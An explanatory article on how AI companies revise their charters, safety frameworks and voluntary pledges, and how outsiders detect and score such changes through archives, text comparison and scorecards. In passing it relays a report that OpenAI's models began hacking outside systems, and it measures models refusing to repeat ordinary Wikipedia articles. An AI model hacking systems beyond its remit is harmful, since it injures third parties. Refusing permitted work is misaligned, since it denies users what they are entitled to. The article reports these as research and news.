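# Revisions to AI companies' charters and public commitments as evidence of strategic change

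## What AI companies have promised and how promises change

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have made many public promises about how they will do it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a charter in 2018. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy in 2023 for testing its models for catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI later wrote similar policies. All of these companies have also signed pledges with governments. They have since rewritten much of what they published, strengthening some promises, weakening others, and occasionally deleting one without announcing it.

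Changes to a company's promises matter to outsiders because they can read the text but can rarely see the decisions behind it. A company that drops a promise to slow down has sometimes changed its plans. How strongly the edit points to a change in plans depends on the kind of promise, how the company changed it, and what else could explain the edit.

A commitment is a public statement, specific enough for someone to check, that a company will or will not do something. A commitment that no law or contract obliges the company to keep is a voluntary pledge. Most of AI companies' promises are voluntary pledges, though laws in California and the European Union have begun to attach duties to some of the documents that contain them.

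### Where the promises appear

The oldest promises are in founding charters and mission statements. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The Charter also defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A mission statement is shorter, often a single sentence, and a company can change it with less notice. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI eventually removed the word "safely" from it.

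Benefit-sharing commitments also tend to appear in charters. These are promises to share the profits from advanced AI, access to it or control over it beyond the company's owners. OpenAI's Charter commits the company to using any influence it gains over AGI to ensure that it is "used for the benefit of all".

Safety frameworks are longer and more technical. A safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. Most set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI writes in its framework that it does "not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold"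 until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine had thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

Usage policies differ from other promises because they mainly bind customers. A company lists what people may not do with its models, which also tells the public what business it will turn away. Companies do sometimes enforce these policies. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor after SpaceX bought it. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the company wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would stay "within our terms of service". But a company can usually rewrite its own usage policy, and customers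 who liked the old prohibitions have little say.

### Joint pledges to governments

The remaining kind of document is a pledge that several companies make together, usually at a government's invitation. In July 2023 seven companies signed one at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as the privacy group EPIC listed them in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies agreed to:

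1. test their models for dangerous abilities and flaws, using outside experts as well as their own staff;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a model, from theft;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. develop ways for users to tell when audio or images come from AI;
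6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they should be used;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

Some of these are easy to check, such as publishing a report on a new model. Others, such as working "toward" information sharing, would be very hard to break. The scope was also narrow, since commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier then set by systems like GPT-4. The companies intended the pledge to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reports that eight more companies, including IBM,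 Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September.

The second large pledge came on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where the UK government and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had signed, including all seven of the first White House signatories. Unlike the 2023 text, it committed each company to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain what the company would do on reaching one. In the extreme, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds. In the full text, which the policy archive AGORA keeps as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies also said that their approaches might evolve and that if so they would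 be open about it, "including their reasons, through public updates". A signatory that quietly loosens its approach therefore has to answer for breaking this commitment as well as for the change itself.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the newest joint pledge, an accord with President Trump, on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no enforcement mechanism had been announced.

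### Commitments, goals, forecasts and contract terms

These documents contain goals, forecasts and commitments, and a reader who treats them all as promises will see broken promises where there are none. In *Our principles*, the newer statement of what guides OpenAI, Altman (2026) wrote: "We want a future where everyone can have an excellent life." This is a goal, and because it names no act or date, no conduct could clearly violate it. The Charter contains a forecast about OpenAI itself, "we expect that safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". If OpenAI had kept publishing everything, the forecast would have been wrong, but nobody could have accused OpenAI of bad faith. The Charter also contains a commitment that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project", and someone could,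 at least in principle, check whether it did.

A contract term differs from all of these because neither side can normally change it alone, whereas a company can edit its own web page in an afternoon. OpenAI, for example, could not cut Cursor off overnight. It gave the longest notice its contract provided for, with a proposed shutoff date in November. Promises to a public authority can be similarly hard to change. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, California "secured concessions" on safety and charitable assets, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

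AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI developers' safety practices, argues that companies should explain their plans for various situations but distinguish those plans from binding commitments. For burdensome measures that would achieve little if only one company took them, it suggests that a company commit to act once it has assurance that all the other leading developers will too, and say what assurance it would accept.

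In practice the sorting comes down to verbs. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how safety frameworks have changed, ranks them on a ladder of four rungs:

| Rung | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "must", "will", "commit to", or a plain present tense ("we test") | Little, if the rest of the sentence is specific |
| 2 | "intend to", "aim to", "expect to" | The company can try and fail |
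| 3 | "may", "could", "consider" | The company can do nothing |
| 4 | "recommend", "encourage" | The act may be someone else's |

OpenAI's "We do not deploy" is the strongest kind of commitment. xAI's framework, by contrast, lists "procedures that xAI may utilize", and xAI could ignore them all without contradicting that sentence. One change of wording can therefore make a promise much stronger or weaker. In one of Zhu's examples, a company first wrote that red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards) "will" lead it to update its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough. In the later version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

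How much a company has promised depends on more than the verb. Amazon's framework says its developers "will apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold, which is the strongest kind of wording but leaves Amazon to judge what is appropriate. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters any of six things: the scope of the commitment, the threshold or trigger, who acts, the strength of the obligation, how much the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Most of the material changes in the study did not depend on the verb alone. Even the word that introduces a list can matter. If a company promises tests "including" four named risks, Zhu treats all four as part of the promise and the loss of one as a real change, whereas the same list after "for example" is only illustrative.

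### What can happen to a promise

A company can do at least seven things with a promise once it has published it.

- It can strengthen it. Between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its safety framework Google DeepMind tightened ten commitments, by Zhu's count, and loosened or dropped six.
- It can weaken it openly. Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and put the change in its changelog.
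- It can remove it silently. Anthropic once promised to keep a list of capabilities that might call for stronger safeguards; version 3.0 of its policy lacks the promise, and Zhu found no mention of the deletion in Anthropic's account of the revision.
- It can make it conditional. OpenAI added a competitor clause, under which it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection.
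- It can publish a newer document and leave the old one up. OpenAI's 2026 principles do not mention stepping aside for a rival, as Euronews (2026) reported, yet the Charter with that clause was still on its website in June.
- It can reinterpret it. OpenAI's mission sentence still speaks of AGI that benefits all of humanity, but a copy of its About page from March 2026, which the Longterm Wiki stored, explains AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".
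- It can leave the words alone and not keep them. Six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories, Mistral and Samsung among them, were missing from METR's list of published frameworks ten months after the deadline.

The example of reinterpretation is the weakest, because the new wording may only be a plain-English paraphrase for visitors. The change could still matter, because the definition determines when promises about AGI begin to apply, and a system might be generally smarter than humans without yet doing most economically valuable work, or the reverse.

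The seven types of change also overlap, since some describe what happened to the obligation and others describe whether the company told anyone. An announced revision is one that the company publicly identifies, with or without reasons. A silent revision is a substantive change that the company doesn't disclose in a changelog or announcement. OpenAI's competitor clause, for example, was an announced revision that also made a promise conditional. A single new version can also contain several types of change. Zhu found that Meta's 2026 framework had 13 commitments that were stronger than before, 11 that were weaker and 57 that were new. Whether Meta weakened its framework overall therefore depends on which commitments count most.

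A promise that disappears from a company's main policy may have moved to another document. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's main policy dropped the company's plans for security audits, but a separate compliance document still includes them in less detail.

### Text and conduct

A company can revise a commitment without changing what it does. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how its framework might need to improve, and now promises one at least every twelve. If Microsoft had only ever held the discussion once a year, the new wording matched its existing practice. If it had held two a year and then cut back to one, its practice became looser. The revision would read the same in both cases, so the text alone can't show whether Microsoft's conduct changed.

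A company's conduct can also change while the wording of its commitments stays the same. A company that promises "appropriate" safeguards, for example, can lower its standard for what is appropriate without editing the text. Some failures never appear in the text. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a late April 2024 Politico report that three of four major developers had yet to give the UK's AI safety institute the access to unreleased models that they had agreed to at an earlier summit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Comparing two versions of a policy would not have revealed this.

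Conditional promises are the hardest to assess. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival applies only when the rival is close to AGI. Pause commitments, of which Anthropic's is the best known, require a company to stop training or releasing models only if the required safeguards are not ready. Until the condition is met, a company that intends to keep its promise may behave exactly like one that has privately given up on it, so the wording is nearly the only evidence available about these promises.

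A revision is evidence of a new strategy only to the extent that it would have been less likely under the old one. A company would tidy its definitions each year under either strategy, so those edits are not evidence of a change. Deleting a burdensome promise shortly before it would have applied is stronger evidence, but it still has at least four competing explanations.

One possible reason for a change is that the company has learned that the original promise rested on a mistake, or that a test did not measure what it was supposed to. The Seoul signatories allowed for this by citing the evolving state of the science. Altman gives an example from OpenAI, which was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model. He now calls that "a misplaced worry".

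Competition is another reason companies change their promises. A safeguard that puts a company at little disadvantage while its rivals use it too may become a serious handicap once they drop it. OpenAI's competitor clause explicitly provides for that situation.

Companies may make some edits for legal reasons. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. This gives a company a reason to remove any commitment it isn't sure it can keep, even if it still intends to try. In its changelog, Microsoft attributed the change in its review schedule to regulatory obligations.

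A promise may also change because the company now wants growth, revenue or speed more than it did when it made the promise. Gioino's article connects the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement with the company's restructuring into a for-profit business, which makes this reading of the edit understandable. More than one explanation can be true at once. A company can honestly learn that a test is uninformative and also be glad to drop it because a rival's release is near.

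## Finding changes by comparing archived texts

Anyone asking why a company changed a promise first has to establish that the wording changed, what it was before, and roughly when the company edited it. A company can overwrite a web page and leave no trace of the old text on its own site, so researchers, journalists and campaigners collect dated copies and compare them.

### How a comparison works

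The first step is choosing the documents, which limits what the comparison can find. Zhu collected the safety frameworks of twelve developers but left out system cards, the reports that companies publish with individual models, because each card describes what a company did at one moment. Zhu also collected nine companion documents to catch promises that had been moved rather than dropped.

The researcher then needs a list of every version that existed. The best source is the company's own version history, followed by its announcements and then the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that stores dated copies, or captures, of web pages. Zhu searched in that order, used other people's trackers only for leads, and never treated a gap in version numbers as proof that a version was missing. Fourteen of Zhu's files came from the Internet Archive. Official filings are also useful, because an officer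 of the company signs them and a government agency keeps a copy.

Two dated copies of a page can only narrow an edit to the period between them. If a sentence appears in the 1 March copy but not in the 20 March copy, the company could have removed it at any time in between.

Whoever saves a copy should record its source and its hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from the file's contents. Changing even one comma produces a completely different hash, so anyone can later confirm that a stored copy is the one the researcher used. Version numbers are a poor substitute, since Zhu found nine cases in which a company had changed a file's text but kept the same address or version label.

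Next, the researcher removes menus, footers, cookie notices and links to other articles, then runs a text comparison on what remains. Pasting a marked-up comparison as plain text removes the strike-through, so the deleted words run into the new ones.

A person, or a program following written rules, still has to decide whether each difference is a punctuation fix, a moved paragraph or a change in what the company has promised. For a single edit, it is usually enough to ask whether the new text allows something the old text ruled out.

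The last two steps are to look for an announcement and to ask the company about the edit. The search has to cover changelogs, blog posts and version histories, since missing one post would make an announced revision look unannounced. The company may reply that the edit was a mistake, or that the promise now appears elsewhere. It has a stake in the answer, but the answer often includes a claim that can be checked against a later copy.

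### OpenAI's mission statement, 2016 to 2024

OpenAI's tax filings are a good example because the series is short and has no missing years. Most American charities must send the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) an annual return, Form 990, that includes a brief description of their mission. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, copied OpenAI's description from each return for 2016 to 2024. He then loaded the nine texts into git, a tool for tracking edits, backdating each entry so that the edits appeared in order. Willison notes that the description has legal weight because the IRS can use it to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption.

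| Tax year | Change from the previous filing | Wording about safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | First filing | "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| 2017 | None | Same |
| 2018 | Loses the lines on building AI "as part of a larger community" and openly sharing plans | Same |
| 2019 | None | Same |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity"; "We think" becomes "OpenAI believes" | Same |
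| 2021 | "Digital intelligence" becomes "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; "most likely to benefit" becomes "benefits" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 | Gains the word "safely" | As in 2021, plus AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2023 | None | Same as 2022 |
| 2024 | One sentence replaces the whole statement: the mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None |

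The table has six different wordings and therefore five changes, one fewer than in the headline of Gioino's article. Gioino also wrote that "safely" had been in every previous filing, but in the texts listed further down the same article, the word appears in only two filings, the first from 2022. Every filing from 2016 to 2023 did contain the phrase "safe AI technology", so the 2024 text was indeed the first without any mention of safety.

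OpenAI added "safely" late, to a statement that already mentioned safety. Anyone who compares only the last two filings could easily assume the word had been there since 2016 and read its removal as the end of a founding principle. The full series also shows edits that got much less attention, such as the 2018 filing's removal of the line about openly sharing plans. In 2021 OpenAI's stated aim changed from helping the world build safe AI to building and deploying it itself, which is arguably a bigger change of strategy than anything in the 2022 text.

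The 2024 sentence wasn't new either, since OpenAI's 2018 Charter gave the mission in nearly the same words, without "safely". For several years, then, OpenAI told the public one version of its mission and the IRS another. The return for 2023, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, already had elements of both. It gave the long mission statement with "safely" in it, but also described the company's work as moving toward "safe, effective, and productive" AI "that benefits all humanity". Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that it rephrased its mission and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

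The date of the edit is less certain than the table suggests because OpenAI completed each return after the tax year it covers. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, signed the 2023 return on 13 November 2024. OpenAI filed the 2024 return in late 2025, according to Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability and noticed the deletion. The wording therefore changed sometime in the year or so between the two filings. That period includes October 2025, when OpenAI agreed with two state attorneys general on the terms of its restructuring.

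Ebrahim reads the new text as a signal that OpenAI now puts profits above the safety of its products. The timing fits his reading, but it would fit equally well if lawyers preparing for the restructuring had replaced an old paragraph with the Charter's sentence, perhaps without anyone singling out "safely". Ebrahim also points out that OpenAI still mentions safety when it discusses the mission on its website. The missing word is therefore weak evidence that the company came to care less about safety.

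A more informative deletion is the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which described OpenAI in every return from 2016 to 2023 but is missing from the 2024 return. OpenAI had kept the phrase through four rounds of edits and dropped it around the time it gave investors ordinary shares without a cap on profits. But the restructuring was public, so the deletion mostly confirms what outsiders could already see.

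The deletion may still have consequences, whatever the motive. OpenAI wrote in the 2023 return that each of its related organisations was "legally bound to pursue" the mission, so removing safety from the mission could narrow that duty. Ebrahim argues that it will now be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. But he also lists terms of the restructuring that put safety duties in a different document. One provides for a board committee whose authority could extend to halting a release.

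### Services that watch for edits

Nobody can do this by hand for dozens of companies, so several organisations keep running records. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and campaigns against what it regards as corner-cutting, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, a log of edits to companies' policy documents, including edits the companies did not announce. Zhu describes it as the closest earlier effort to a systematic study, but says it lacks a defined measure and a test of reliability. An entry in the Watchtower is good evidence that the edit happened, because anyone can compare the two texts. The log is a poor basis for estimating how often companies weaken their promises, because a campaigning group has reason to look hardest for alarming cases.

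A research group at the University of Bremen runs Open Terms Archive's current collection on generative AI, which covers 56 documents from 12 services. It has taken copies twice a day since November 2025, so a researcher can usually date an edit to within half a day. The documents are mainly companies' rules for using their products, which makes the collection more useful for studying usage policies than charters or safety frameworks.

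Monitoring can also stop. An earlier Open Terms Archive collection began in September 2023 as a project of the law school clinic at Sciences Po in Paris, and volunteers took it over when the research ended. It had grown to 48 services and 141 documents when tracking ended on 1 December 2025, three weeks after the Bremen collection started. The Bremen collection does not include at least 36 of those services.

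ConductAtlas, a commercial service, covers 59 AI platforms and sells alerts to companies that depend on them. Its software stores a hash of each page, and when the hash changes it compares the sentences, writes a summary and rates the severity. Some of the changes it finds are important. In October 2026, for example, it reported that Cursor had removed from its privacy policy an explicit statement that it does not sell or share personal data for certain kinds of advertising. A customer without an older copy would have had trouble noticing the removal.

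The same process also produces false alarms. On 21 July 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) reported that OpenAI had updated its Frontier Governance Framework by modifying one sentence in the document's "reference section". The modified text was a "Keep reading" list of links to three recent posts on OpenAI's site. OpenAI had published a new post, which took the top place and pushed out the oldest link. ConductAtlas's summary also misidentified the post that was replaced, naming an article about teenagers that had only moved down one place.

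Three weeks later, a post about cyber defence appeared in the list, and ConductAtlas again reported a change to the framework, writing that it "now leads with this cybersecurity-focused governance piece". Neither comparison included any text from the framework's rules. The service rated both changes as low in severity, which limits the harm, but someone who counted its entries would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had revised a safety document twice.

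The text that ConductAtlas tracked was eight sentences long, far too short for a safety framework, so the software was probably tracking the page that introduces the document. If OpenAI had rewritten the framework and left the introductory page alone, the hash would have stayed the same and triggered no alert. Stripping the page furniture would have prevented the false alarms, but preventing this more serious error requires checking that the stored text is the right document.

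### The White House pledge on Anthropic's website

In early March 2025, The Midas Project posted on X that Anthropic had removed the 2023 White House commitments from its website. They had been on the company's page for tracking its voluntary pledges, which had been renamed from "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" to "Transparency Hub". The posts highlighted the promises to share information about risks and to research bias and discrimination. A separate pledge on image-based sexual abuse was still there. The news site People of Color in Tech put the bias promises in its headline, *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). President Trump had recently revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and several technology companies were deleting language about diversity, so it was easy to suspect a political motive.

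Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in the same thread, "This isn't a change in substance." He added that the company was working on a fix and still followed the commitments.

Later copies of the page include the promised fix. In the version dated 28 August (Anthropic, 2025), the White House commitments are fourth in a list of eight pledges. The restoration was limited, though, because the page also names the related pledges under each of the company's practices, and the 2023 White House commitments do not appear under any of them.

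The Midas Project was right that the text had been removed, and Clark's account is consistent with what happened next. But the record would look the same if the company had meant to drop the pledge and changed its mind when someone noticed. In either case, removing a joint pledge from one company's tracking page does not withdraw the pledge.

Anthropic's own archive does not show when the list came back. One stored copy (Anthropic, 2024) includes the White House pledge and is marked as last updated on 19 November 2024, but it also mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project on AI and jobs that the company launched in February 2025. Somebody had therefore edited the page after the date printed on it, so the copy could come from before the deletion or after the repair. By July 2026 Anthropic was offering one archived copy of the page for each half-year since January 2025. That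 is more than most companies provide, but copies so far apart can easily miss a deletion that lasts a few weeks.

### What archives miss

Gaps between captures are the most common problem. Zhu knew of three framework versions that could not be found anywhere. If a company makes an edit and reverses it between two captures, neither capture shows the edit.

Pages can also move to a new address. The text of the 2023 White House commitments is no longer on the White House site but is now on a site that preserves the Biden administration's pages. Software that monitored only the old address could have recorded this move as a deletion. Some pages load part of their text only when a visitor clicks, so that text can be missing from the archived copy and appear to have been removed.

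Companies can block crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically, or put documents behind a login. ConductAtlas says it checks daily where it can. In October 2026 it still listed Google DeepMind as "Monitoring pending", with no provisions on record, so the absence of alerts about that company was not evidence that its documents were unchanged.

Companies sometimes describe their changes to a document without keeping the earlier versions public. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, has a changelog that describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the portal that hosts the framework, so readers cannot check the changelog against the texts.

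### Looking for unpublished changes in what models refuse

Archives don't hold the policies that companies never publish in full, including many of the detailed rules on what their models should refuse to write. Researchers can instead give a model the same requests every few weeks and look for changes in its answers. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system called AI Watchman to do this.

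The researchers began with 421 social and political topics, most of them from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, and matched them to 3,121 Wikipedia articles. They used a fixed version of each article so that later Wikipedia edits could not affect the results. About every two weeks, their system prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat each article, and counted a refusal when the reply contained phrases such as "I can't repeat". It also ran the articles through OpenAI's separate moderation filter once a week.

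Refusals were rare, ranging from 1.2% of articles for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. The lower figure for GPT-5 matched what OpenAI had announced about that model, which suggests that the method can detect a real change. It also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the moderation filter showed no such increase. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusals of articles about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards.

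These percentages make the changes look larger than they are, because the researchers matched each topic to only about ten articles. The jump in GPT-5's abortion figure came from two of them, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Models also give different answers to the same request. Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 repeated 173 articles, more than 5% of the collection, on some attempts and refused them on others. About 70% of its refusals cited the length of the text, even though it repeated hundreds of longer articles, so the reason a model gives for refusing is not a reliable guide to the rule behind the refusal.

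Dai and colleagues therefore repeated some of the requests to GPT-4.1 a hundred times each. The model explicitly refused to repeat the article "Abortion", which had only recently begun to trigger refusals, 88 times, and avoided repeating it the other 12 times. It always refused "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated article. Chance is a poor explanation for the earlier results on "Abortion", because a model that had been refusing it 88% of the time all along would have gone two rounds in a row without refusing it only about once in seventy tries.

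The result for "Anti-abortion movements" is harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 refused it 75 times out of 100, although the regular rounds had never recorded a refusal. Either the model had changed since the last round or single requests had been missing refusals. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no hundred-run baseline from before the spike. They concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased.

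The cause is much less clear. On 3 September, Texas legislators passed a bill that lets private citizens sue distributors of abortion medication. The researchers raise the possibility that OpenAI was responding to the bill, but say they can only speculate. The increase on Israel coincided with heavy news coverage of ceasefire talks. Because this increase appeared in GPT-4.1 but not in GPT-5, they suggest that OpenAI may have been testing a policy on one model or adjusting its models at different rates. An update to GPT-4.1 for an unrelated purpose could also have caused the increase, without any decision at OpenAI about Israel.

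## Scorecards that compare promises with conduct

Scorecards are outsiders' main tool for finding broken promises that a text comparison cannot reveal. Their makers break a pledge into items, decide what counts as evidence for each, and check whether the companies did what they said. The results depend heavily on the choice of items and evidence. Meta, for example, tied for fifth among sixteen companies on one scorecard, but another listed it among those that had not fully kept their pledge.

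### The White House commitments

The most thorough scorecard for a single pledge is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers the fifteen original signatories of the 2023 White House commitments and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 items, each an excerpt from the pledge. A company got one point for an item if its own published documents showed that it had done what the item required, and zero otherwise. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item, using evidence up to the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements.

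One item comes from the promise to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". A company earned the point only if it stated that it restricted access to the weights in particular, not just to code or data. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point because it had described an internal service, AccessManager, that controls access to sensitive resources, including the weights. Anthropic got zero because it discussed tools for managing access in its policy but did not specifically say that they applied to weights. The two companies may well have guarded their weights equally tightly. OpenAI finished with 25 points and Anthropic with 24, so this item accounts for the gap between first and second place.

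OpenAI's 25 points amount to 83%. Anthropic followed with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was slightly over half. The published paper puts it at 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results, and the summary on the conference's website puts it at 52%. Averages for the individual commitments varied much more:

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
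|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Many companies got full marks because their models produce neither |
| Public reporting | 64% | All sixteen reported what their models can do |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share non-public information with the government |
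| Testing for dangerous abilities and flaws | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk that the pledge lists |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The paper's results section gives the average score for weight security as 22.9% instead of 17%. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which gets all three points by default in the detailed scores, on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models. Without those points, the average drops to 16.7%.

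Companies like Meta and Stability AI could reasonably complain that they got no default points for weight security, where both scored zero. Both publish the weights of their models, so protecting those weights from theft has little purpose after release. With the three points that Palantir received, Meta would have tied with Google for third place. But the pledge covers unreleased weights, which even a company that publishes its models has reason to protect until release.

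A low score is better evidence that a company disclosed little than that it broke a promise. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its weights well but not say how, because the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that at least one company met each of the weight-security items, so the others could probably disclose more without endangering themselves. The reply is convincing for rewards offered to people who report weaknesses, since people have to know about a reward to respond to it. It is less convincing for programmes to detect insider threats, which only Anthropic said it had.

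The scores also depend on judgment. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the items. Companies earned about half the points, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the pledge. The researchers gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation. They were stricter about the promise to share information, requiring companies to share more than what was already public, although Meta had argued that publishing information about its models was enough.

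It is also unclear whether the pledge applied to every model the researchers scored. They scored each company on its flagship model, and for Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model that may not have been powerful enough for the pledge to cover.

Even a high score would not show that the pledge changed a company's behaviour. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which companies also do to advertise. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better fit the July group's business practices. If so, these companies signed promises that they were already keeping or could easily keep, and their scores are little evidence of what they would do when a promise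 became hard to keep.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul pledge was easier to score because it required a specific document, a safety framework, by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025) released its Seoul Commitment Tracker that month. The tracker recorded whether each of the sixteen signatories had publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. It also gave letter grades for the quality of the policies as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented.

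*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists six companies as having met the commitments, four as having partly met them and six as having fallen short. The ten that had not fulfilled every component included Meta, xAI and Mistral. Six companies got an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, so even the companies that met the commitments did not get good grades. The Midas Project thought the risk thresholds were vague and incomplete at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

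The count of companies that fulfilled the Seoul pledge is more reliable than the grades, since anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. But the count also involves some judgment. Meta's framework promised certain security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable", and reasonable people could disagree about whether a framework with that qualification fulfills the pledge.

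Some of the February 2025 verdicts are now out of date. xAI had only a draft framework at the deadline. It then missed its own 10 May deadline for the final version, according to a Midas Project finding reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025). In July, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report, despite promising in Seoul to disclose what its models can do. The company has since adopted a framework, and the latest version took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026). Mistral still had no full framework by that summer, and neither did Zhipu, another signatory, which now calls itself Z.ai.

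By this measure, xAI has caught up and Mistral has not. But publishing a framework fulfils only the first part of the promise. Outside experts reviewed xAI's practices in June 2026, shortly before the new version took effect, and found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model.

### The AI Safety Index

Those experts were working on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which is much broader than the other two scorecards and is not tied to one pledge. Staff at the institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. Seven academics and governance experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighting each indicator as they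 saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

The table gives the overall results and the results for three of the domains. The safety frameworks domain covers published policies, risk assessment covers the tests that companies ran, and current harms includes safety benchmarks and reported incidents.

| Company | Overall grade (points out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
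|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

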